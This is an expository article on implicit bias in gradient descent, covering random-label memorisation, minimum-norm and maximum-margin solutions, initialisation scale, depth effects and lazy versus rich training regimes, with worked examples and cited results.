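# Implicit Bias in Gradient Descent and Control over How Neural Networks Generalise

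## Why does the training data not settle what a network learns?

Modern neural networks have so many adjustable parameters that they can match their training data in many ways, and two networks that match it equally well can behave quite differently on new inputs. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others, when no penalty in the training objective accounts for it. Researchers study implicit bias to explain why large networks perform so well on new data. They also hope engineers could use it to control what a network learns.

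A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and produces an output, such as the word "frog". The architecture sets the general form of the function, and the weights determine which function of that form it is. Training starts from initial weights, usually random, and compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of training examples. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those outputs are.

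Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L(w) its gradient and η the step size. The gradient over millions of examples takes a lot of computation, so in practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of examples at each step.

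A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data. Such a network can usually interpolate, meaning it can fit every training example exactly or to within a fixed small tolerance. Many different settings of the weights do this with essentially the same training loss.

### Memorising random labels

The older explanation of why a trained model works on new data relied on capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical result that if capacity is small relative to the amount of data, error on the training set is probably close to error on fresh data from the same source. The result gives no such guarantee for a model that can fit any labels.

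Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels no longer had any relation to the images. Then they trained ordinary networks on this data without retuning anything. The networks below were trained without a weight penalty or data augmentation (extra training images made by cropping or altering the originals).

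| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (an image network) | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.48% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the same network, trained with the same settings, generalised well from true labels but memorised random ones, which left it no better on new images than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Training on the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Much smaller networks can also memorise. Zhang and colleagues proved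 that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

Capacity cannot explain the gap between the first two rows, because it is the same in both. Counting only the capacity of the functions that SGD actually reaches doesn't explain it either. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if those functions were a small, simple subset of what the network could express, training on random labels would have left a large training error, and it left none. The classical theorems remain true, but these networks don't meet their conditions.

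Penalties and augmentation don't account for most of the generalisation either. Adding both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, they raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

The networks in the first and third rows are nearly the same size and were trained on the same images with the same true labels. Both classified every training image correctly, but one scored 33 points higher than the other on new images, so the data cannot explain the difference.

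### One equation, two weights

A model with two weights and a single training example is enough to show how a training procedure chooses. Let the input be (1, 2), the right answer 5, and the model's output the weighted sum of the inputs. Fitting the example exactly then means solving

w1 + 2w2 = 5.

The weights (1, 2), (5, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 3) all fit the training data exactly, as does every other point on the line w1 + 2w2 = 5. For the new input (1, 0), the output is w1, so these four solutions give 1, 5, 3 and −1.

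Gradient descent ends at one of the solutions, and which one depends on the starting weights. Here the loss is half the squared error, ½r², where r = w1 + 2w2 − 5. Its derivative is r with respect to w1 and 2r with respect to w2, so the gradient is r times (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the error is −5, and a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The next step moves them to (0.75, 1.5). The error halves with each step, and the weights approach (1, 2). If they start from (3, −1), the same procedure on the same data takes them towards (3.8, 0.6), which fits equally well because 3.8 + 1.2 = 5.

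The reason takes four steps.

1. Every gradient is a multiple of the data vector (1, 2), so the weights only ever move along that direction.
2. The direction (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2). Movement along (1, 2) therefore leaves the quantity 2w1 − w2 unchanged. It is 0 at the start (0, 0), and 7 at the start (3, −1).
3. The end point must satisfy w1 + 2w2 = 5 and also keep the starting value of 2w1 − w2. Two equations in two unknowns have one solution here: (1, 2) if the starting value is 0, and (3.8, 0.6) if it is 7.
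4. Every solution of the original equation has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for some number t. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared length is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. Hence (1, 2) is the solution of smallest Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of the weight vector.

(The steps must be small enough for the process to converge at all. Each one multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, so here any step size below 0.4 will do.)

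The same argument works with more than two weights. Let the rows of a matrix X be the n training inputs and let y be the list of right answers, with at least as many weights as examples. As Zhang and colleagues show, each SGD step adds a multiple of one row to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are therefore always a combination of rows, w = Xᵀα for some list of coefficients α. An exact fit requires Xw = y, so XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution when the rows are linearly independent. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a component perpendicular to all the rows, so its weight vector is longer. If the weights start elsewhere, they end at the exact fit nearest to the starting point. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives this result for linear regression in general.

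This result, called the minimum-norm theorem, identifies the solution that training reaches but does not guarantee that the solution is correct. If the true rule behind the example were (5, 0), gradient descent from zero would still produce (1, 2) and be wrong on most new inputs. In practice, a smaller norm does not reliably mean better generalisation. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got 1.2% test error with a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. The theorem is also specific to this way of writing the model and this optimiser, and other choices can lead to different solutions on the same line.

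### Implicit and explicit regularisation

Statisticians have long kept weights small by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss, which is called explicit regularisation. In the running example, the penalty can be (λ/2)(w1² + w2²), where λ sets its strength. The best weights are then (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 1, the weights shrink to about (0.83, 1.67), but the fit is worse because the output on the training example is 4.17 instead of 5.

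As λ shrinks towards zero, the penalised solution approaches (1, 2), the point that gradient descent from zero reaches without a penalty. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that this limit and the gradient descent solution coincide for any such linear system with an exact solution, and notes that the match is specific to the linear case. The practical difference is that an explicit regulariser worsens the fit somewhat, while an implicit bias does not, because it only selects among solutions that already fit.

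Implicit bias is also called "implicit regularisation" in many papers. Inductive bias is the wider term for everything other than the training data that determines how a learner generalises, including the architecture and the training procedure.

### Two kinds of new input

"New data" can mean examples set aside from the same source as the training data, which are used to measure ordinary test error, or inputs unlike those the model was trained on, where what it does is called out-of-distribution behaviour. Much of the practical importance of implicit bias comes from this difference.

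In the running example, suppose the second input number is always twice the first, in both the training data and the ordinary test data. The weights (1, 2) and (3.8, 0.6) then give the same output on every test input, so more testing of this kind cannot distinguish them. On (2, 4), for instance, both give 10. But on (1, 0), which breaks this pattern, the first weights give 1 and the second give 3.8.

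*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the training data did not settle what a model learned. The model was fitted to a simulated epidemic and had two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the time D for which a person stays infectious. Only the growth rate, β − 1/D, can be inferred from early case counts, so many pairs of values fit those counts equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The initial guess for D determined which pair gradient descent returned.

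They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. They averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, and 25.9% on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in varied settings. All 50 copies share these large drops, so the seed does not explain them. The relevant result for implicit bias is the spread between copies, which was about 0.1 percentage points (one standard deviation) on the ordinary test and 2.4 points on the pixelated images. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its pixelated one. Scores spread much less on ObjectNet than on the pixelated images, only about twice as much as on ordinary images of the same classes, but two copies typically disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with a quarter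 of those ordinary images.

### Spurious features

When a network scores well on tests but behaves badly elsewhere, a common cause is a spurious feature, meaning something in the input that predicts the label in training but not in the situations that matter. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documents a clear case in a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so anyone who knew where an X-ray came from could make a decent guess at the label without looking at the lungs.

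Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. The trained network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third system, in Indiana. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for both of the original two, so the X-rays gave the first network enough information to tell the hospitals apart.

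To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was at fault, the researchers built training sets in which only those rates varied. When both training hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The researchers could not rule out that other differences between hospitals also played a part.

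The pneumonia case differs from the 50 image classifiers in a way that limits what implicit bias can do. The classifiers, trained from different seeds, were tied on the ordinary test, so something other than that score had to determine which one training produced. In the pneumonia data, using the hospital feature improved the ordinary test score. D'Amour and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of failure. A training procedure biased against the hospital feature would have had to work against the evidence in the training data, and the remedy that worked was to change the data.

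### What a trainer can set

Someone who trains a network has seven main things to choose:

- the architecture, including the number of layers and their width;
- the initialisation, above all how large the starting weights are;
- the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights (SGD is one);
- the step size;
- the batch size, the number of examples behind each gradient estimate;
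- weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and is, under plain SGD, the explicit penalty described above;
- the training data.

Changing the training data is the obvious way to control what a network learns, and often the most effective. But data are expensive to collect, and nobody can gather examples of every situation a model will later face. It is still unclear how much the other six choices can change what a network learns when the data stay the same, and whether anyone can predict the effect of a given choice.

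## Which classifier does gradient descent provably choose?

The minimum-norm theorem concerns squared error, where the weights stop moving once they fit the data exactly. Most classifiers are trained with a loss that stays above zero for all finite weights, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. A theory of which classifier gradient descent chooses therefore has to describe the direction in which the weights grow.

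A linear model with output w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, assigns each example to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, according to the sign of the output. The exponential loss on one example is e^(−y w·x). The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), is almost identical when the output is large and has the correct sign, and cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. If the data are linearly separable, some w classifies every training example correctly. Doubling that w changes no classification but lowers the loss, and repeated doubling brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. This is true of every separating direction, so minimising the loss does not single out one of them.

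Gradient descent nevertheless ends up in one particular direction, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies y ŵ·x ≥ 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than ln ln t. The first term therefore swamps it, and the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ.

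That direction is the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. The distance from an example to the decision boundary is y w·x divided by the length of w. If the nearest example has y w·x = 1, its distance is one over the length of w, so the shortest such w puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. Statisticians already knew that a squared-length penalty on the weights leads to this classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero, which parallels the result for regression. Unlike in regression, the starting weights do not affect the limit.

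(One technicality: the model here has no separate constant term. Adding one as an extra input fixed at 1 gives the maximum margin in the enlarged input space, which is generally a slightly different boundary from the usual support vector machine's.)

### Why the nearest examples take over

With the exponential loss, each step moves the weights along

−∇L(w) = Σ e^(−y w·x) y x,

a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its own input vector, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the example moves further onto the correct side.

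Suppose two examples have outputs of 2 and 3, both correct. Their factors are e^(−2) and e^(−3), so the nearer example counts 2.7 times as much. If the weight vector grows five times longer in the same direction, the outputs are 10 and 15, and the nearer example counts about 148 times as much. At ten times the original length, the ratio is about 22,000. As the weights grow, only the nearest examples matter, and the weight vector becomes a combination of those examples with non-negative coefficients. For a linear model, that property identifies the maximum-margin solution.

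The argument depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss fell like 1/u in the output u, its slope would fall like 1/u². The nearer of the two examples would then count 2.25 times as much as the more distant one at every length of the weights, so the more distant example's influence would never become negligible. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

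### How long it takes

An example with two points can be solved exactly. Multiply each input by its label, so that a correct output is always positive, and let the resulting points be (1, 0) and (0, 2). The loss is e^(−w1) + e^(−2w2). Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Here it obeys

dw1/dt = e^(−w1) and dw2/dt = 2e^(−2w2).

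If both weights start at zero, the solution is w1 = ln(1 + t) and w2 = ½ ln(1 + 4t). The maximum-margin vector is (1, ½), the shortest vector with w1 ≥ 1 and 2w2 ≥ 1, so w1/w2 should approach 2.

| Time t | Loss | w1/w2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 1.82 |
| 4 × 10^59 | 3 × 10^−60 | 1.98 |

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes ten million steps to reach the third row. Reaching the fourth would take more steps than any computer could run, and the ratio there is still 1% short of its limit.

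The difference affects predictions. The model classifies both training points correctly in every row, but it puts the new input (1, −1.8) in the negative class at t = 100 and in the positive class at t = 1,000,000. The starting point also affects the ratio at ordinary training times. If the weights start at (0, 3), the ratio at t = 100 is 1.38 instead of 1.54, but the two runs agree to two decimal places by t = 1,000,000.

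The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost every dataset the error in the classifier's direction falls like 1/ln t, so halving that error means roughly squaring the training time. Real training runs stop long before the limit, so they produce a classifier partway to the maximum-margin one, and we can't tell from the theorem alone how far along it is.

Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. Over the same period, the loss on the held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory explains how this loss can rise while the error falls. As the weights grow, every output becomes more extreme, so each remaining mistake adds more to the loss.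 Stopping when the held-out loss started to rise would have ended training near epoch 50, with an error of 12.4%. But most of the improvement after that point came while the network was still misclassifying some training images, so margin growth after a perfect fit can explain only a little of it.

### Homogeneous networks

Doubling a linear model's weights doubles its output, and many networks have a similar property. A network is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^k. ReLU networks are the main example. Each of their neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network with k layers is homogeneous of degree k if it has no bias terms (constants added to the sums, unrelated to implicit bias). Because larger weights inflate the output, the fair measure is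 the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of y f(w; x) over the training examples divided by ‖w‖^k. Here f(w; x) is the network's output and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that once the network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, a smoothed version of this margin never falls again. Their proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. Homogeneity gives an exact formula for the lengthening, from which it follows that the smoothed margin rises whenever the vector turns. Because the margin has a ceiling, there must be moments when the vector lengthens while hardly turning. At those moments the weights nearly satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Ji and Telgarsky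 (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, added that under gradient flow the direction does settle down instead of circling forever. (*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) carries the margin analysis over to two other optimisers.)

Margins grow slowly in networks too. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits with a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10^−800, far too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent.

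Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that this slowness can be unavoidable. Their network has two ReLU neurons and two training points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels, so the best place for the boundary is 0. Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator tends to a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln t. The boundary therefore approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t, unless that constant is exactly zero. They argue, but have not proved, that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since a large network can contain a small one like this.

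### KKT points

The first-order conditions in Lyu and Li's theorem are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The problem is to find the shortest w for which y f(w; x) ≥ 1 on every training example. A KKT point is a w that meets these constraints and can be written as

w = Σ λ y ∇f(w; x),

with one coefficient λ ≥ 0 for each example, which must be zero unless that example has y f(w; x) = 1 exactly. Roughly, the examples at the limit block every small change that would shorten w, as far as a first-order calculation can detect.

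For a linear model, every KKT point is a global optimum. A network's constraints are not convex, so its KKT points may be global optima, only local optima, or neither. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) found in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that, even in a very small network, gradient flow can converge to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

Their example has two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled 1, and a network with two hidden ReLU neurons. Suppose that initially the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. An inactive neuron has zero gradient, so the second never changes and the first must fit both examples alone. It ends up pointing along (0, 1), the only direction that activates it equally on both inputs. Because the inputs point in nearly opposite directions, each has a component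 of only ¼ along that direction. Scaled so that both outputs equal 1, the neuron has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2, so its weights have a total squared length of 8. Using a separate neuron for each example would give the same outputs with a squared length of about 3.9 and roughly double the normalised margin.

The end point is not a local optimum either. Tilting the first neuron slightly towards one input lets its weights shrink. The second neuron can then make up the difference on the other input, and the overall weight norm still falls. Gradient flow does not find this improvement because the second neuron is switched off.

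Standard random initialisation produces this starting condition with a fixed positive probability. Moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions makes the loss of margin arbitrarily large. However, Vardi and colleagues proved that fully connected networks without any nonlinearity reach the global optimum at any depth. Two-layer ReLU networks reach at least a local optimum if, at the end point, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example. With three or more layers, that condition does not guarantee even a local optimum.

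### Very wide networks

The failure above happened because no neuron was available in the right direction. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied the opposite extreme, a two-layer network with infinitely many neurons that initially point in every direction. They showed that if gradient flow converges, it converges to a global maximum of the margin.

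The margin here is relative to the variation norm, which is the smallest total neuron weight needed to build a function. When the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, this margin can stay large however many irrelevant inputs there are, which leads to good guarantees on new data from the same source. Training only the output layer also maximises a margin, but under a different norm that does not generally have this advantage.

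They assume convergence in their theorem and give no bound on how long training takes or how many neurons a finite network would need. The proof covers the squared ReLU but not the ordinary ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Their experiments suggest that ordinary ReLU networks behave similarly.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

Most modern networks are not homogeneous. Many have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and many use smooth variants of the ReLU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the margin theorems to a large class of non-homogeneous networks.

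Departures from homogeneity matter less as the weights grow. Suppose an output contains one term that is quadratic in the weights and another that is linear. Multiplying the weights by 100 makes the first term 10,000 times larger and the second only 100 times larger, so in the limit the quadratic term alone decides the class. Cai and colleagues call a network near-homogeneous if its departure from exact homogeneity grows more slowly than its leading term. For such networks, the normalised margin again rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. With some extra smoothness, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the leading term alone. As Vardi and colleagues found, such a point need not maximise the margin, even locally.

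The class includes ResNet-50, the image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 times, but only without batch normalisation. The usual version has batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The class also excludes networks with softmax attention, such as the standard transformers used in language models.

| Theorem | Model | Loss | Conditions on training | Limiting direction |
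|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soudry and colleagues | Linear | Smooth and decreasing, with an exponential tail | Separable data; fixed step size below a bound set by the data and loss; any start | Maximum margin |
| Lyu and Li | Homogeneous | Exponential, logistic or cross-entropy | Loss falls below a threshold that guarantees a perfect fit; gradient flow, or small steps if the network is smooth (not ReLU) | KKT point |
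| Chizat and Bach | Two layers, infinitely wide, homogeneous of degree 2, smooth | Exponential tail | Gradient flow; initial neurons in every direction; convergence assumed | Global maximum margin in the variation norm |
| Cai and colleagues | Near-homogeneous; smooth for the KKT result | Exponential | Loss falls below a stricter threshold that depends on the departure from homogeneity; gradient flow, or gradient descent if the network is twice differentiable | KKT point for the leading term |

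The gradient descent version of Cai and colleagues' theorem holds for any step size, however large, provided the loss has already fallen low enough for that step size.

### Regression with ReLU neurons

When a ReLU network predicts numbers under squared error, its weights can converge to finite values, as in linear regression. The effects of early training can then last, because the weights don't keep growing and erase them. If a neuron switches off on an example early in training, that example stops contributing to the neuron's gradient, which can change the final weights.

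How much it changes depends on the geometry of the data. If the training inputs are all orthogonal to each other, earlier work found that gradient flow still reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly. But a counterexample with three training examples shows that no general rule of this kind holds, even for one neuron.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed an intermediate case, in which the inputs are random and have many more dimensions than there are examples, so they are nearly at right angles to each other. They studied networks of one or two neurons with fixed output signs, trained by gradient descent with small steps. The labels can take any values whose sizes stay between two positive bounds. The effective number of dimensions has to exceed a large constant times n², where n is the number of examples,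 and has to be larger still if the label sizes vary widely.

Under these conditions, each neuron's pattern of active and inactive examples soon stabilises. With high probability, the final weights are a distance of order √(n/s) from the minimum-norm solution, where s is the total variance of the inputs. Lai and colleagues proved both upper and lower bounds of this order, so the final weights are close to the minimum-norm solution but not equal to it. With 100 examples and a million independent inputs of variance 1, √(n/s) is 0.01.

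The gap is small, but the minimum-norm solution is also short in this setting. Fitting a label of size 1 on an input of length √s takes a weight vector of length about 1/√s, and fitting a sizeable share of n nearly perpendicular examples takes one of length around √(n/s). The gap is therefore of the same order as the solution, and the predictions of the two on a new input can differ by a similar proportion.

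## How do initialisation scale, depth and width change the solution?

In plain linear regression, gradient descent goes to the exact fit nearest the starting weights, so changing those weights only shifts the end point. If a model computes each coefficient from several weights, the size of the starting weights also changes what kind of solution gradient descent finds.

### Initialisation scale

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) worked out this effect exactly for diagonal linear networks in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but each coefficient is written as w_i = u_i² − v_i², and training adjusts u_i and v_i. Every u_i and v_i starts at the same value α, so every w_i starts at zero. The network can express the same functions as a plain linear model and differs from it only in its parameterisation.

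For one training example with inputs x_i and loss ½r², where r is the error, gradient flow gives the solution in three steps.

1. The slope of the loss with respect to u_i is 2r x_i u_i, so du_i/dt = −2r x_i u_i. For v_i the sign is opposite: dv_i/dt = 2r x_i v_i.
2. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes the change exponential. The solutions are u_i = αe^(x_i s/2) and v_i = αe^(−x_i s/2), where s is −4 times the error accumulated over training.
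3. Squaring and subtracting gives w_i = α²(e^(x_i s) − e^(−x_i s)) = 2α² sinh(x_i s).

The function sinh(z) is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. For the running example, w1 + 2w2 = 5, an exact fit requires

2α²(sinh s + 2 sinh 2s) = 5,

which fixes s for each α.

| α | s | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
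| 0.01 | 5.06 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

When α is large, a small s is enough. The weights are nearly proportional to the inputs, so the solution is close to (1, 2), which has the smallest Euclidean norm. When α is small, s has to be large, which makes sinh 2s far bigger than sinh s, so w2 is far larger than w1. As α approaches 0, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights). Solutions with small ℓ1 norm tend to be sparse, meaning most of their weights are zero.

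The solutions in all four rows give the same output for every input whose second number is twice its first, but on (1, 0) the output falls from 1 to 0.016 as α shrinks. Changing this one hyperparameter therefore changes the model's out-of-distribution behaviour without affecting its ordinary test results. A small α gives a nearly correct solution if the true rule is (0, 2.5), but a less accurate one than a large α if the true rule is (5, 0).

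For any number of training examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if training reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one that minimises

Q(w) = α² Σ q(w_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Near zero q(z) is about z²/4, so for large α the sum behaves like the squared Euclidean norm. For large |z| it is about |z| ln|z|, which leads to the ℓ1 norm as α goes to zero. In plain linear regression, gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to its starting values, but this rule generally does not hold for u and v here.

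In the table, w1 shrinks roughly in proportion to α once α is small. It shrinks this fast because one input is twice the other. If the training input were (1, 1.1) with the same answer, 5, the sparse solution would be (0, 4.55), but α = 0.01 would give (1.30, 3.36). To bring w1 down to 0.016, α would have to be about 10^−13. In general, a moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest Euclidean norm, but getting close to the smallest ℓ1 norm can require an exponentially small α. Very small starting weights also slow training, because the gradient is zero when u and v are both zero.

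The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when α is large. If u1 and v1 start twice as large as u2 and v2, the large-α solution moves from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), while the small-α limit stays at (0, 2.5).

The preference for sparse solutions can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If only r of d inputs affect the answer, training with small α requires on the order of r log d examples to find a good rule, while training with large α requires on the order of d, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

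Woodworth and colleagues also studied deeper versions, with w_i = u_i^D − v_i^D. The limits for large and small α are the same at every depth D, but for D ≥ 3, α no longer has to be exponentially small for the solution to come close to the sparse limit. An explicit penalty on the squared weights would behave differently, because the resulting penalty on w changes with depth.

### Depth and the order of learning

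In a diagonal network, each input has its own weights. An ordinary deep linear network instead multiplies the input by whole matrices, with no nonlinearity between the layers, so its output is W2W1x or a longer product. Like a diagonal network, it can express only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case by splitting the task into components. The correlations between inputs and outputs form a matrix, and the singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up with these patterns, then each component develops independently. Let s now stand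 for a component's strength in the data and u for its strength in the network. In suitable units of time,

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because of the factor u, then rapid, then slow again as u approaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so stronger components are learned first.

Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1 in the data and both start at 0.001 in the network. At time 2, the network has learned more than 99.9% of the strong one and about 5% of the weak one. A model with a single weight matrix instead obeys du/dt = s − u, and would have learned about 86% of each. Learning the components in sequence therefore comes from multiplying layers together, and smaller starting weights lengthen the time between learning one component and the next.

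In simulations, the formula also fitted linear networks whose small random starting weights were not aligned with the components. A network with a nonlinear activation function followed similar curves on the same data, which had the structure of a family tree, though Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this probably depends on the problem. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work in which the same dynamics reproduced qualitative features of how children learn concepts, including the progression from broad categories to finer ones.

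In this analysis, only one function minimises the loss if the network's hidden layer is wide enough. The order of learning then affects what the network has learned if training stops early, but not the function it finally reaches. In problems with many exact fits, the order can also affect the final function.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix completion is such a problem. The training data are some of the entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films, and the task is to fill in the rest. Any values in the empty cells fit the training data. Researchers usually assume that the true table has low rank, meaning it is a sum of only a few patterns. All but a few of its singular values are then zero.

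Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, filled in the missing entries of a table by writing it as a product of N matrices and training these by gradient descent from small random values. The tables were 100 by 100 with a true rank of 5 or 10. The factors were also 100 by 100, so the architecture did not limit the rank. Products of three or four matrices were much more accurate than products of two when few entries were observed, but all depths did well when many were.

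The explanation is that each singular value σ changes at a speed equal to the strength of the gradient along that component multiplied by Nσ^(2 − 2/N), where N is the number of matrices in the product. If the gradient is equally strong along a component of size 1 and one of size 0.01, both change at the same speed when there is a single matrix. The larger one changes 100 times as fast in a product of two matrices, about 460 times as fast with three, and 1,000 times as fast with four. A few components therefore grow large enough to fit the data before the others have changed much, and the resulting table has low rank, or nearly so.

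Earlier researchers had conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, started from small enough weights, minimises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values, and the matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm). Arora and colleagues proved a version of this for any depth, but only for measurements whose matrices commute (give the same product in either order). Under that theorem the bias is the same at every depth, but in their experiments depth clearly mattered. When few matrix entries were observed, the trained products had a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution but a higher nuclear norm. They concluded that perhaps no single norm describes the bias. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) gives a matrix problem in which training can drive every norm towards infinity.

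Starting scale and width both matter here as well. Woodworth and colleagues completed 10-by-10 tables of rank 1 from 60 observed entries, using a product of two matrices with k hidden units and random starting weights of standard deviation α. When α²k was well below 1, training came close to the minimum nuclear norm. When it was well above 1, training fitted the observed entries but left the missing entries almost unchanged from their random starting values.

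### The lazy and rich regimes

That failure is an extreme case of lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. For weights w close to their starting values w0, the output is approximately

f(w; x) ≈ f(w0; x) + ∇f(w0; x)·(w − w0).

The right-hand side is linear in w, though usually not in x. Fitting it is linear regression on the entries of ∇f(w0; x), which stay fixed during training. The minimum-norm theorem therefore applies, so gradient descent on squared error ends at the exact fit nearest to w0.

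The neural tangent kernel summarises this linear model. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w; x)·∇f(w; x′).

A small training step on x′ changes the output on x by minus the product of the step size, the error on x′ and K(x, x′). The kernel K therefore measures how much training on one input affects the prediction on another. In the lazy regime, the kernel keeps its initial value, which depends on the architecture and the starting weights but not on the labels. In the rich regime, it changes during training as the network's internal features adapt to the task, a process called feature learning.

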